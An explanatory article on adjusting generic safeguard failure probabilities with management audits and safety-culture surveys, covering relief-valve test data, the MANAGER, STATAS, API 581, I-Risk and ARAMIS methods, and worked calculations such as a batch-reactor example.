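# Adjusting safeguard reliability estimates with process audits and safety-culture measures

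## What a generic reliability figure is, and what audits and surveys measure

A safeguard, which the process industry calls a barrier, is equipment, software or human action that stops a dangerous situation from becoming an accident. Examples are a relief valve that opens before a vessel bursts and an operator's response to an alarm. Risk analysts give each safeguard a probability of failure. When a site has had too few failures to estimate this probability, they use an average over many sites, which is the same for a well-run plant and a badly run one. Since the 1980s, analysts have tried to adjust the average for individual organisations using audits of management and surveys of safety culture. They still disagree about how to do this and whether to do it at all. The same question applies to developers of software and AI, who publish figures or judgements about how well their own safeguards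 work.

### One valve and its numbers

In a relief valve, a spring presses a disc onto the top of a nozzle. The disc stays shut at normal fluid pressure, which is typically 80 to 90 per cent of the pressure at which the valve should open. If the pressure rises above that setting, the disc lifts and lets fluid out. Leaks are usually only a nuisance, but a valve that sticks shut is dangerous, and in normal running it looks the same as a working one.

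A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when needed. In a plant risk study, an analyst might use a PFD of 0.01 for a relief valve in clean service and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. The analyst multiplies these by a failure frequency, in events per year. If the pressure in a vessel runs too high once in ten years and the valve's PFD is 0.01, an unrelieved overpressure occurs about once in a thousand years. Adding the operator as a safeguard reduces this to about once in ten thousand years if the two failures are independent, which they may not be at a plant that neglects both its valves and its operators' training.

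Real demands on a valve are rare, so sites take valves out and test them at intervals. If valves fail at a constant rate of λ per year and the site tests them every T years, the average PFD is roughly

PFD ≈ ½ × λ × T

since a valve that fails at a random moment has, on average, half the interval left to run before someone finds it stuck.

Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg*, applied this to the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear site that tests all its relief valves in one workshop. They had 195 tests of used valves of one narrow type, covering about 738 years of service. In thirteen tests the valve was stuck shut, which they defined as needing at least one and a half times its set pressure to open. They traced each failure to its cause and attributed seven to the user. Four of those valves had stayed in service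 11 to 15 months past their test date, one had stood outdoors without weather protection, and two contained a carbon-steel part where the site had wanted stainless steel throughout. They attributed the other six to chance. The causes were steel surfaces that had stuck together, corrosion between unlike metals, and a wrong spring that the manufacturer had fitted.

Six failures in 738 years is a rate of 0.008 a year, and thirteen is 0.018. With the site's average test interval of 3.8 years, the formula gives PFDs of about 0.015 and 0.033. The lower figure is close to what this literature means by the design PFD, the value if every supporting condition is met as specified. The higher one is the operational PFD, the value under the management actually in place. The split between them rests on judgement. Two of the "chance" failures were found in valves six and eight weeks overdue for testing,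 and a wrong spring counts as chance only from the buyer's point of view. The team also chose a type of valve that sticks more often than most, so neither figure holds for relief valves in general. Still, the user's own practices roughly doubled the failure rate, which few studies can show valve by valve.

Engineers often state only the band a figure falls in. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four such bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a factor of ten. The bands below are from Schönbeck (2007), *Human and organisational factors in the operational phase of safety instrumented systems*. The PFD column is for safeguards that face a demand less than about once a year, such as a car's airbag, and the hourly column is for those in frequent or continuous use, such as its brakes.

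| SIL | PFD | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Both Savannah River figures fall in SIL 1, so the doubling doesn't change the level. A doubling from 0.006 would have moved the valve from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Schönbeck complains that most of the literature focuses on the level a system achieves at start-up and pays little attention to whether the site maintains it.

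### What a generic rate already contains

Few sites have 195 tests of one kind of valve. The rest rely on a generic failure rate, which is the number of recorded failures divided by the amount of equipment that could have failed and the time it was in use. Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), ran a joint project with the Netherlands on updating such rates for chemical plants. HSE's *The major accident failure rates project* treats the counts of accidents and equipment as the two essential parts. The rate will be too low if leaks go unreported and too high if the vessels in service are undercounted.

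The published tables also have a narrower purpose than their users sometimes assume. HSE derived the values in its *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) for land-use planning advice on what may be built near a hazardous plant. HSE warns that the values may not account for every factor relevant to a plant's own safety report. If the set has no value for an item, the inspector estimates one after talking to specialists.

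A pooled rate counts failures from every cause. Bukowski and Gross (2010), in *Results of Root Cause Analyses of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Failures*, examined 44 failed valves from a shared industry database of more than 5,600 tests and separated out the failures that reasonable changes to processes or procedures might prevent. The database includes these failures, so its average rate partly reflects overdue tests and bad purchasing. Anderson, in *European State-of-the-Art Research*, concludes that generic rates should reflect average conditions because they include all causes of failure.

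An analyst can adjust a pooled failure rate up or down, because some sites manage their equipment better than average and some worse, but can only raise a rate that assumes perfect upkeep. A pooled rate already includes ordinary lapses in maintenance, so adding a penalty for them counts them twice.

It is not always obvious which kind of rate one has. The engineering firm exida predicts a device's failure rate from its design and a database of failure rates for its parts. According to Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, the developers of the method originally thought that these predictions left out whatever users did on site. Repeated comparison with field data persuaded them that an average safety culture and average maintenance had been in the numbers all along. They now treat the prediction as the middle of a five-step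 scale, the Site Safety Index, and place each site on it with a questionnaire or, more precisely, an on-site audit. (Goble works for exida, which sells the software.)

### The factor of 1000

Very different organisations can own identical equipment. In *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness* (1992), Williams and Hurst objected that generic data implied the same average for all sites "regardless of the quality of safety management systems employed". These data came mainly from power stations and large chemical plants in North America and Europe. Williams and Hurst put the possible differences between sites at a factor of 1000, a figure they took from the Rijnmond study of 1982, a risk assessment of six installations in the industrial area near Rotterdam.

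The factor of 1000 is easy to misread because two sources apply it to different things. Williams and Hurst describe a spread between the failure frequencies of many components, such as pipes and vessels, whose failure could cause a large leak. Anderson, citing Hurst, describes a difference of three orders of magnitude in safety performance between technically similar installations. Anderson's claim is much stronger, because pipes and vessels differ in material, size and contents, and a spread across components reflects those differences as well as the quality of management.

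It may also contain disagreement between data sources. Risktec's *essence of the accuracy and acceptability of failure rate data* (2018), a consultancy's presentation, lists five published failure rates for gaskets. They range from 0.026 to 0.000005 a year, a factor of about 5,000 for one kind of component, before any adjustment for who maintains it.

Williams and Hurst attributed the spread to management because an earlier review of pipe and vessel failures had judged that better safety management might have prevented, or safely recovered, over 80 per cent of them. But if perfect management removed 80 per cent of failures, the rate would fall to a fifth of the average, not to a thousandth. The percentage doesn't refute a large factor either, because it sets no limit on how far bad management could raise the rate. The Savannah River comparison, which does isolate the user's practices, gives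 a factor of two, but it compares ideal with actual upkeep at a single site, not a good site with a bad one. It is hard to doubt that well-run and badly run plants differ, but the figure of 1000 is poor evidence of how much.

### What an audit examines

A management audit systematically examines how an organisation controls its safety work, and often produces a score. For a doctoral thesis on two ammonia terminals and a fertiliser plant, Basri inspected the sites, interviewed managers and workers, observed hazardous tasks, and reviewed documents and accident records. He then gave each site a management factor, which the analyst multiplies by the generic rate. A factor of 1 represents average management.

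The questions themselves are mundane. MANAGER, the audit method that Williams and Hurst used, covers twelve areas:

- written procedures, incident reporting, safety policy and formal safety studies
- organisational structure, maintenance, training and the management of change
- emergency resources, control-room instruments and alarms, fire protection, and other human factors such as shift patterns and manning

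Under written procedures, the auditor asks whether the instructions are dated and show a revision number, whether their style suits foremen and operators, and whether they "cover operational limits, with reasons for these". Under maintenance, the auditor looks at deferred work, the treatment of safety-critical items and quality checks on purchases. These topics match several of the Savannah River failures quite well. Four valves were overdue for testing, and two contained a part that the site had not wanted. Poor practice in the areas an audit covers could therefore plausibly lead to a stuck valve. Whether audit scores track failures in practice is a separate, empirical question.

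An audit also covers only a sample of what could be assessed. Anderson describes a trial at a Dutch oil refinery in which pairs of auditors held 19 interviews over three days, each lasting 15 to 45 minutes. The underlying model contained more than 8,000 points to assess, which the team had cut to fewer than 500 beforehand.

### What a survey asks, and the difference between culture and climate

The term "safety culture" came into use through the international report on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and many definitions have followed. Cooper (2000), in *Towards a model of safety culture*, collects a number of them, and most refer to shared values, beliefs and habits of behaviour that bear on safety. A questionnaire records what employees say they think and perceive, not their habits, and the sum of their answers at one time is the safety climate. Cooper criticises researchers for using climate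 as a substitute for culture, which leaves out much of the larger concept. He also points out that one department may put safety before production while another does the reverse, a difference that a site-wide average would hide.

Most questionnaires cover leadership, commitment, communication, involvement and incident reporting. Employees typically rate how far they agree with a series of statements. Two invented examples are "I can raise a safety concern with my manager without fear of retaliation" and "When we fall behind schedule, safety checks still get done". To check the second statement, an auditor would ask for the test records. A survey relies on answers from the people who do the tests, who may know about shortcuts missing from the records but may not want to report them.

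The safety-culture survey used at Savannah River falls well short of a measuring instrument. The site's contractor sends groups of employees a short "pulse" survey of multiple-choice questions and two open ones. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2023) found that the samples were too small, that only 34 per cent of recipients answered on average, and that the validity and reliability of the questions were "indeterminate". The monitoring had also concentrated on worker safety, which is distinct from the condition of equipment such as relief valves. The assessors thought better of the programme as a whole, because a steering committee reads the survey alongside interviews, focus groups, field observations and other safety records. This is a reasonable way to run a site, but it doesn't produce a number that could be used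 to multiply a failure rate.

### Calibration, and four views of the correction

A stated probability is calibrated if it matches the frequency that people later observe. For example, safeguards with a stated PFD of 0.01 should fail in about one demand out of a hundred. Engineers also use "calibrate" to mean adjusting a figure towards data. This doesn't guarantee calibration in the first sense, because adjusting a PFD with an audit score can move it further from the true value.

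Checking calibration requires observed failures, and good safeguards rarely fail. It takes roughly 300 demands in a row without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a PFD is below 0.01. In a 2021 comparison, Bukowski and colleagues checked four predictions, each adjusted for the Site Safety Index, against field records that covered 11.7 million operating hours (about 1,300 valve-years) but contained only two failures. All four predictions lay inside the 70 per cent confidence intervals, but for one relief valve the interval ran from 115 to 2,378 failures per billion hours, so a prediction three times as high or a fifth as high would also have fallen inside it. They also propose to measure a site's index by comparing its observed failure rates with the predicted ones. That may be useful, but the same comparison cannot then be used to test the index.

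Analysts treat management quality in four ways when they estimate the failure figure. The oldest is to score the organisation and scale the figure by the score, either for the whole site or for each barrier. Other analysts model management as a shared cause, so that a single weakness makes several safeguards more likely to fail together. Bayesian statisticians correct the figure with the site's own failure data and use the audit, at most, for a starting estimate. Some critics would leave management quality out of the figure and have people judge it separately.

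## Multiplying a site's failure rate by a management score

The simplest correction converts an audit into a single number and multiplies every generic failure rate at the site by that number. A risk study of a chemical plant uses many such rates, for pipes, flanges, vessels and valves. But one maintenance department usually looks after most of the equipment, the same managers approve modifications, and most operators get the same training. If maintenance, the review of modifications and training are poor, nearly everything on the site should fail more often.

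An analyst who leaves the generic rate unadjusted is also making a judgement about the site. This is equivalent to applying a factor of 1, which assumes, without checking, that the site's management is average. Williams and Hurst accepted that a number from an audit might be only a crude estimate. It should be judged by whether it gives a result closer to the site's true failure rate than a factor of 1 does.

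### MANAGER and its uneven scale

Pitblado, Slater and Williams described the audit method MANAGER in 1990. Auditors ask questions in twelve areas, then judge how well the site manages safety overall and express that judgement as a management factor. The factor is 0.1 for a completely good plant, 1 for a completely average one and 100 for a completely bad one.

The scale covers a factor of 1000, to match the spread in failure frequencies that Williams and Hurst took from the Rijnmond study. They explained that the split is uneven because high-hazard industries are already fairly safe, so further improvement takes a great deal of effort, while performance can easily fall once standards slip. For example, a relief valve's PFD is roughly proportional to the interval between tests, so a site that tests its valves every two years would have to test them every ten weeks to cut the PFD to a tenth.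 The PFD would rise tenfold if the site just stopped testing for twenty years.

In about fifty audits, the factors ranged from 0.5 to 8, and no site came near either end of the scale. The scores spread further on the bad side, but that can't confirm the reasoning behind the scale, because the assessors' scale already stretched further that way. Williams and Hurst also report that the scores nearly always agreed with the opinions of people who knew the plants, but this is weak evidence because those people included the assessors.

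### Weighting the audit by past failures

MANAGER relies heavily on the assessor's overall judgement. Researchers working for HSE wanted the importance of each audit area to come from accident records instead. They examined 921 failures of pipework and its fittings and 230 failures of vessels, taken from national and international databases. Hurst and Ratcliffe, in *Development and Application of a Structured Audit Technique*, describe how the researchers classified each failure in three ways:

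- by its direct cause, such as corrosion or excess pressure
- by the stage of the plant's life in which the fault arose, such as design or maintenance
- by the kind of check that could have caught it, which might be a hazard study, a review of human factors, a check on a completed task or a routine inspection

Suppose a vessel bursts because its designers specified too small a relief valve and nobody noticed during the hazard study. The direct cause is excess pressure, the fault arose in design, and the missed check was the hazard study. The direct cause alone is little help to an auditor, because excess pressure, which accounted for 45 per cent of the vessel failures, can result from a designer's mistake or an operator's. The other two labels identify work that an auditor can examine. Design faults that a hazard study should have caught made up 29 per cent of vessel failures. Another 24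 per cent arose in normal operation and could have been prevented by a review of human factors.

Hurst, Bellamy and Wright, in *Research Models of Safety Management of Onshore Major Hazards*, proposed using these percentages to weight the audit areas. An auditor can then ask extra questions about design without increasing its weight, whereas in a questionnaire that simply adds up points, extra questions would make design count for more. However, the weights reflect where failures came from and don't measure how much sites differ. If every site did its hazard studies equally well, the 29 per cent would not help identify which site was safer.

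HSE turned this research into STATAS, the Structured Audit Technique for the Assessment of Safety Management Systems. Pairing five stages of a plant's life with four kinds of check gives twenty combinations, and STATAS covers the eight that matter most. Together these account for 84 per cent of pipework failures and 83 per cent of vessel failures. Each has its own set of 40 to 80 questions.

The auditors are meant to look for a complete loop of control, not work through the questions as a checklist. In a complete loop, the site sets a standard, carries it out, checks the result and revises the standard if the result is poor. For training, Hurst and colleagues would want to see a defined level of competence, a formal programme to reach it, an assessment of whether trainees had reached it, and a way of changing the programme if they hadn't. For relief valves, the equivalent would be a test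 interval, a workshop that does the tests, a list of overdue valves that somebody reads, and a shorter interval for any type that keeps sticking. A site with an excellent written procedure can still fail if nobody acts on the overdue list.

Two auditors interview people from senior managers to fitters and compare what they hear with documents and with conditions on the plant. They then rate each area on a five-point scale. Hurst and Ratcliffe expected an average site to show some management activity in most areas, but with informal procedures and little feedback. A site well below average would have no measurable controls and probably some hazardous conditions. A site well above average would have working control loops that were producing improvements.

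STATAS produced ratings and recommendations, and Hurst and Ratcliffe listed converting the ratings into a risk figure as work still to do. A European research programme continued this work, developing the audit PRIMA (Process Risk Management Audit) and trying it at six sites.

### Combining eight ratings into one factor

In 1999 Papazoglou proposed a formula for this conversion, which Milazzo, Maschio and Uguccioni (2008), in *Frequencies assessment of loss containment*, set out:

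log f(site) = log f(median) + Σ aᵢxᵢ / 100

Here f(median) is the median failure frequency from worldwide experience, and the logarithms are to base 10. The weight aᵢ is the share of past failures attributed to audit area i, scaled so the eight weights add up to 100. The rating xᵢ is −1 for a good area, 0 for an average one and +1 for a poor one. A site's frequency can therefore range from a tenth of the median, if all eight areas are good, to ten times the median, if all eight are poor.

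Papazoglou chose this range because release frequencies in Britain's official accident reports varied between plants by about two orders of magnitude, roughly evenly on either side of the median. Some of that variation must come from differences in equipment, and some from luck, since most plants have very few releases. A formula that attributes all of it to management therefore tends to make the factors too extreme.

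The formula also conflicts with the percentages behind its weights. For vessels, the hazard study of the design would carry about 35 of the 100 points, because it accounts for 29 of the 83 per cent of failures that the eight areas cover. If a site is good in this area and average in the others, its factor is 10 to the power of −0.35, or about 0.45, which cuts the failure rate by about 55 per cent. But design faults that the hazard study missed caused only 29 per cent of the failures, so even a perfect hazard study could cut the rate by no more than 29 per cent. The larger cut can't be justified by assuming that a site with excellent hazard studies also does other things well, because the auditors have already rated the other areas average.

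A similar test applies to the factor of 0.1 for a site that does everything well. In a breakdown of pipework failures that Milazzo and colleagues reproduce, 7.6 per cent had causes that no check could have caught, chiefly accidents spreading from neighbouring equipment, natural events and sabotage. To reach 0.1, a site would have to prevent about 97 per cent of the other failures. The best possible plant might achieve that, but a plant with merely good marks in every area probably doesn't.

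### The management factor in API 581

The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes a method, API 581, that refineries and chemical plants use to decide when to inspect vessels, pipes and tanks. It has brought the single multiplier into routine use. Kaley (2025), in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*, traces the technology to DNV, the consultancy that also developed MANAGER. An industry group reviewed and extended it from 1993 and approved the first full report two years later. In the third edition, according to DNV's *3rd edition of the API RP 581 RBI standard*, the calculation is

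probability of failure = generic failure frequency × management systems factor × damage factor

The damage factor represents the corrosion, cracking or other deterioration that may be present in one piece of equipment, and it grows with time. The management systems factor comes from a questionnaire. In the version that the software company ReliaSoft describes in ReliaSoft's *Defining the Management Score*, 101 questions on subjects such as maintenance, training and inspection carry a maximum of 1,000 points. The handbook of another software supplier, Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology* (2024), gives the conversion, where p is the score as a percentage of the maximum:

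management systems factor = 10^(1 − 0.02p)

A site with 700 points has p = 70, so the exponent is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and the factor is about 0.4. If a vessel has a generic failure frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year and a damage factor of 10, its estimated frequency falls from 3 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000 a year. A score of 50 per cent gives a factor of 1, zero gives 10, and 100 per cent gives 0.1. An analyst with no audit can set ReliaSoft's program to assume 500 points, which leaves the generic rate unchanged.

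The management factor usually doesn't change which equipment a site inspects first, because it is the same for every component, but it does change when inspections are due. In Cenosco's program, an inspection is due when the calculated risk reaches a limit the company has set. With a management factor of 0.4, the damage factor can grow to two and a half times its usual value before the risk reaches that limit. A site can therefore get longer intervals between inspections by answering a questionnaire well, so it is important that the answers are accurate.

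The fourth and current edition of API 581, dated January 2025, appears to keep the factor. Gul (2025), writing some months later in *Statistical Risk-Based Inspection*, still describes a base frequency that analysts adjust for damage and for safety management, though he doesn't give the formula. API now describes the method a little more modestly, changing "quantitative procedures" in *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) to "semiquantitative analysis procedures" in the 2025 edition. Kaley, who has sat on an API committee, would retire the method. She recalls that its sponsors settled for simplified estimates because computers in the early 1990s couldn't support fully quantitative ones.

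The conversion formula looks like a convention. It sets the average at a score of exactly 50% and assigns a factor of ten to every further 50 percentage points, and failure data would be unlikely to produce such round numbers. Milazzo and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the procedure for defining the factor was "still not consolidated".

The three methods agree about the best plant but not about the worst:

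| Method | Best plant | Average plant | Worst plant | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANAGER | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | The assessor's overall judgement after questions in twelve areas |
| Papazoglou's formula | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Eight ratings, weighted by past failures |
| API 581 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Points from a questionnaire |

### Whether the factor counts bad management twice

Multiplying a pooled failure rate by a management factor doesn't count the failures caused by bad management twice. The pooled rate already includes those failures, and the factor measures only how far a site departs from the average. Hurst and colleagues accept that the generic rates HSE uses contain the contribution of management "in a non-specific way".

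This reply is correct, but it depends on "average" meaning the same thing in the audit as in the failure data. If the generic rate is a pooled average, the factors of all the sites that supplied the data must average 1 when weighted by the amount of equipment at each site. Otherwise the corrected rates would add up to more or fewer failures than those sites had.

An uneven scale makes this condition quite hard to meet. If sites are of equal size, it takes fourteen with a factor of 0.5 to balance one with a factor of 8. At the extremes of MANAGER's scale, it takes 110 completely good plants to balance one completely bad plant. A symmetrical formula doesn't solve the problem either. Under API 581, a site that scores 30 per cent has a factor of 2.5 and a site that scores 70 per cent has a factor of 0.4. Their scores average 50 per cent, but their factors average about 1.45, so the method predicts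 45 per cent more failures for the pair than for two average sites. This is harmless if the generic figure is a median, as Milazzo and colleagues say of API's figures, because the mean of such a distribution lies above its median. If the generic figure is a pooled average, the corrected rates are too high overall.

The auditors' average site may also differ from the average in the failure data. Hurst and Ratcliffe defined an average site by what they would expect to find there, such as informal procedures and little feedback, and said that research on firmer reference points was continuing. They didn't derive the definition from audits of the plants whose failures make up the generic rate. Those failures also accumulated over time, so if management has since improved, a site that is average today is better than the average in the data, and its factor should be below 1.

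API 581 also counts some inspection work twice, which this reply doesn't address. The damage factor depends partly on how effective inspections are, so a site that inspects its equipment well gets a lower one. Cenosco lists inspection quality among the things that determine the management factor too. The overlap is only partial, because the damage factor concerns the inspection of one vessel and the questionnaire concerns the whole programme. But multiplying the two factors treats them as separate, even though they partly reward the same work.

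### Failures that management can't change equally

Using one factor for the whole site assumes that good management reduces every kind of failure by the same proportion, which the accident records contradict. Human-factors faults in normal operation account for 24 per cent of vessel failures but only 11 per cent of pipework failures. If poor management of operations doubled these failures at a site, its vessel failure rate would rise by 24 per cent and its pipework failure rate by 11 per cent. A weighted audit can allow for this with separate weights for vessels and pipes, but MANAGER and API 581 use one number for both.

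Milazzo and colleagues object that Papazoglou uses fixed weights, as if every plant had the same mix of failure causes. They would first remove the causes that a plant's own precautions have eliminated, then apply the audit to the remaining rate. In one survey they cite, corrosion caused 9.3 per cent of pipework failures, so an analyst would reduce the generic rate by 9.3 per cent for a plant that had ruled corrosion out. This makes the starting figure more realistic, but the analyst must then avoid crediting the plant for the same precautions again in the audit.

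The differences are larger for what happens after a leak. Hurst and colleagues extended their analysis to three later steps in an accident, and found that management affects each of them differently:

- Staff may fail to shut off a leaking pipe. Where the cause of such a failure was known, 45 per cent were preventable, and about half of these depended on design, such as the length of pipe between valves. Most of the others involved shutting valves by hand. The researchers suggested that an audit should adjust only the probability of shutting off the leak by hand.
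- The released material may catch fire. At least 37 per cent of ignitions from pipework and 46 per cent of ignitions from vessels involved human and managerial influences that ordinary risk studies leave out. An example is maintenance work that brings a source of sparks near a leak.
- People outside the site may not get away in time. A cloud of flammable vapour typically ignites within seconds or minutes, before any evacuation, so they had no grounds for adjusting this probability at all.

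A management factor of 2 therefore doesn't justify doubling every probability in a site's risk study. The multiplier makes most sense for the frequency of leaks, where several causes that management can influence add together. It makes much less sense for an individual safeguard, whose failure may depend on one maintenance team or on none. The later methods I-Risk and ARAMIS address this problem by adjusting safeguards separately.

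### What HSE did with it

HSE had its land-use planning advice in mind. Before advising on houses or a school near a hazardous plant, it may calculate the risk to a person at various distances. Underestimating the risk may lead to people living too close to the plant, while overestimating it leaves land empty unnecessarily.

A management factor can move the boundary of restricted land a long way. Williams and Hurst give results for two bulk chlorine storage sites with nearly identical plant but management factors of 0.9 and 1.7. The individual risk fell to 1 in 100,000 a year at 290 metres from the better-managed site and at 400 metres from the other. If the boundary is a circle, it encloses about 26 hectares in the first case and 50 in the second, so a less than twofold difference in the management factor nearly doubles the restricted area.

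HSE funded the research but didn't commit to using the result. Both 1992 papers carry a warning that the work was exploratory and did not automatically apply to HSE's advice. Hurst and Ratcliffe wrote the next year that the division that inspected plants was "not committed to adopting any such system at this time", although it was interested in how audits might support ordinary inspections. HSE seems to have kept using average failure rates. According to HSE's *Failure rates for atmospheric storage tanks for land use planning*, its planning casework uses generic failure rates.

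A management factor is hard to use in land-use planning because houses last much longer than an audit result stays valid. The two companies with the chlorine sites had recently been privatised and were still reorganising when the auditors visited. If HSE had allowed houses 290 metres from the better-managed site and its management had then declined to the other site's level, the residents would have been 110 metres too close. A refinery that uses API 581, by contrast, can repeat the questionnaire and bring its next inspection forward.

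## Adjusting each barrier by the management functions it depends on

A single factor for a whole site can't show when a site tests its relief valves on time but trains its operators badly. Later methods therefore adjust each barrier's reliability estimate only for the parts of management that the barrier depends on. A relief valve depends on the people who buy, install and test it. An operator's response to an alarm depends on training, clear procedures and enough staff in the control room.

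Adjusting each barrier separately is more realistic than using one multiplier, but the analyst needs a weight for every link between a management function and a barrier. Hardly any site has had enough failures to estimate even one of these weights, so the adjusted reliability estimates depend considerably on where the weights come from.

### I-Risk: from 8,000 audit points to 120

The European research project I-Risk began in 1995. Anderson explains that the project before it had linked management to the risk of a leak only at a very general level. The I-Risk team wanted to adjust the quantities engineers use to calculate that risk, such as the interval between tests, the frequency of routine maintenance and repair time.

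At Savannah River, for example, a test interval of 3.8 years gave the relief valves a PFD of about 0.015. If an audit showed that the workshop usually tested a year late, the analyst would put 4.8 years into the formula and get 0.019. This correction represents a physical delay that anyone can check against the test records. Operator error has no equivalent quantity to adjust, so the analyst still has to judge how much poor training raises its probability.

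The team traced each quantity back to eight "delivery systems", a company's arrangements for supplying what a piece of work needs. The company has to provide enough people with the authority to act, make sure they are competent and committed, and settle conflicts between safety and other demands. It also has to provide communication, procedures, usable equipment and controls, and the right spare parts. As in STATAS, the auditors look for a complete loop of control in each system.

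The number of things to assess grows quickly. Repair time alone has 17 components, which cover the wait before work starts, access to the part, the repair itself and the return to service. Each component may depend on several delivery systems, and each system has a loop with several steps. These combinations produced the more than 8,000 audit points.

Before the trial at the Dutch refinery, the team removed most of the separate checks by finding where the company used one arrangement for several purposes. If one department trains all the fitters, for example, an auditor needs to examine their training only once. The audit showed that the company shared its arrangements even more widely than the team had thought, which reduced the number of checks from about 500 to about 120.

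The reduction made the audit feasible, but it also shows that barriers at a real site are less separate than the method suggests, because some of the 120 arrangements must each support many barriers. Merging can also introduce error, since treating a good and a bad arrangement as one can hide the bad one. Anderson wanted a more transparent way to decide what to merge.

In 1998, the team was still analysing the data and could not yet estimate how management affected the refinery's risk. The trial therefore showed that auditors could carry out such an audit in three days, but not that the adjusted figures were more accurate.

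### How ARAMIS adjusts a barrier

ARAMIS, a later European project, built on I-Risk but left out the intermediate quantities, linking the audit ratings directly to each barrier's PFD. Schönbeck calls this a simplification of reality that makes the approach practical. Duijm and Goossens proposed the formula in *Quantifying the influence of safety management on the reliability of safety barriers* (2006), and Duijm later built it into a program, described in *SafetyBarrierManager, a software tool to perform risk analysis using ARAMIS's principles* (2017).

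Duijm counts something as a barrier only if it responds to a dangerous situation. A scheduled activity, such as testing a relief valve, is a management measure that keeps the barrier in working order. The testing gets no PFD of its own because the valve's PFD already includes its benefit.

The analyst assigns each barrier to one of eleven types, according to what detects the danger, what diagnoses it and what acts on it. In a relief valve, hardware does all three. In a manual shutdown after an alarm, hardware detects the danger and a person decides what to do. Classifying barriers this way helps the analyst notice incomplete ones, such as an alarm that nobody has to act on or a shutdown valve with nothing to trigger it.

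Each barrier then needs a design PFD. ARAMIS also has criteria for judging the barrier itself, which de Dianous and Fiévez, in *ARAMIS project*, give as its response time, its efficiency and the level of confidence it deserves. Finally, an audit rates eight management issues from 0 per cent, if the site meets none of the requirements, to 100 per cent, if everything works perfectly. The operational PFD follows from

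log(operational PFD) = [1 − Σ(1 − Sᵢ)Bᵢ] × log(design PFD)

where Sᵢ is the rating of issue i, written as a number from 0 to 1, and Bᵢ is the weight of that issue for the type of barrier. The eleven types share four sets of weights:

| Management issue | Hardware | Temporary | Rule-based action | Improvised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | 0% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Staffing and availability | 0% | 29% | 58% | 87% |
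| Competence | 0% | 36% | 72% | 100% |
| Commitment and conflict resolution | 0% | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Communication | 0% | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Procedures and goals | 0% | 9% | 18% | 40% |
| Purchase, building and installation | 43% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Inspection, maintenance and replacement | 17% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum | 60% | 147% | 233% | 368% |

Temporary barriers include protective clothing and fences around repair work. In rule-based action, an operator follows a procedure or responds to an alarm in a practised way. Improvised action is what people do in an emergency that no procedure covers.

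If all the ratings are perfect, the sum in the formula is zero and the PFD stays at its design value. Each shortfall makes the bracket smaller, which raises the PFD towards 1 because the logarithm of a probability is negative.

### The batch reactor

Duijm's example is a chemical reactor that can overheat if its contents are not mixed or if someone puts in the wrong amounts. Operators can add water in the first case and catch the mistake by checking the recipe in the second. If the temperature rises anyway, a hardware system dumps water into the reactor. If the contents still boil, a relief valve should prevent the vessel from bursting.

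The ratings come from the ARAMIS user guide and describe a fairly good site. Staffing and purchasing score 100 per cent, competence 86, communication 85 and safety culture 75. Commitment, procedures and maintenance each score 80. For the recipe check, which is a rule-based action, the shortfalls multiplied by their weights are:

- safety culture: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.038
- competence: 0.14 × 0.72 = 0.101
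- commitment: 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040
- communication: 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075
- procedures: 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036

They add up to 0.289, so the bracket is 0.711. The design PFD is 0.1, whose logarithm is −1, and the operational PFD is 10 to the power of −0.711, or 0.195. Duijm gives 0.196. His figures for all four barriers are close to what the weights give, though the one for the water dump is about 9 per cent too high:

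| Barrier | Design PFD | Operational PFD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators add water | 0.02 | 0.064 | 3.2 times |
| Operators check the recipe | 0.1 | 0.196 | 2.0 times |
| Hardware dumps water | 0.02 | 0.025 | 1.2 times |
| Relief valve | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 1.3 times |

No single site-wide factor could reproduce these increases. The ratings triple the PFD of one barrier and barely change that of another with the same design PFD, because the site is weaker in the management functions that operators depend on.

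Duijm concludes that even a modest drop in management quality, from 100 to 80 per cent, may double the frequency of the worst outcome. In his calculation, the frequency of a burst vessel rises from about once in 12 million years to once in 6 million. The example may understate the effect, because with only the events and barriers he lists, the frequency of a burst would rise between three and four times. With the design PFDs, the temperature rises 0.00142 times a year and the water dump fails in 2 per cent of cases, which makes 2.8 boilings in 100,000 years. Duijm's table has 8.6, perhaps because his diagram includes another route to boiling.

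### What the culture survey adds

Duijm, Andersen and colleagues (2005), in *Development Of Barrier-oriented Audit Protocols And Safety Culture Questionnaires*, describe how ARAMIS combined an audit with a safety-culture questionnaire, which they tried at a few Dutch and Danish sites. The questionnaire is the natural source for the culture rating, although the reactor example uses a default of 75 per cent.

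The safety-culture survey makes little difference to the result. If a site scores zero for safety culture but is perfect in every other respect, the PFD of a rule-based action rises from a design value of 0.1 to 0.14, and that of an improvised action rises to 0.18. If the site scores zero for competence instead, the PFD of the rule-based action rises to 0.52. In the reactor example, the default culture rating raises the PFD of the recipe check by only 9 per cent. Giving the survey a small weight seems wise, because such questionnaires can be poor measuring instruments.

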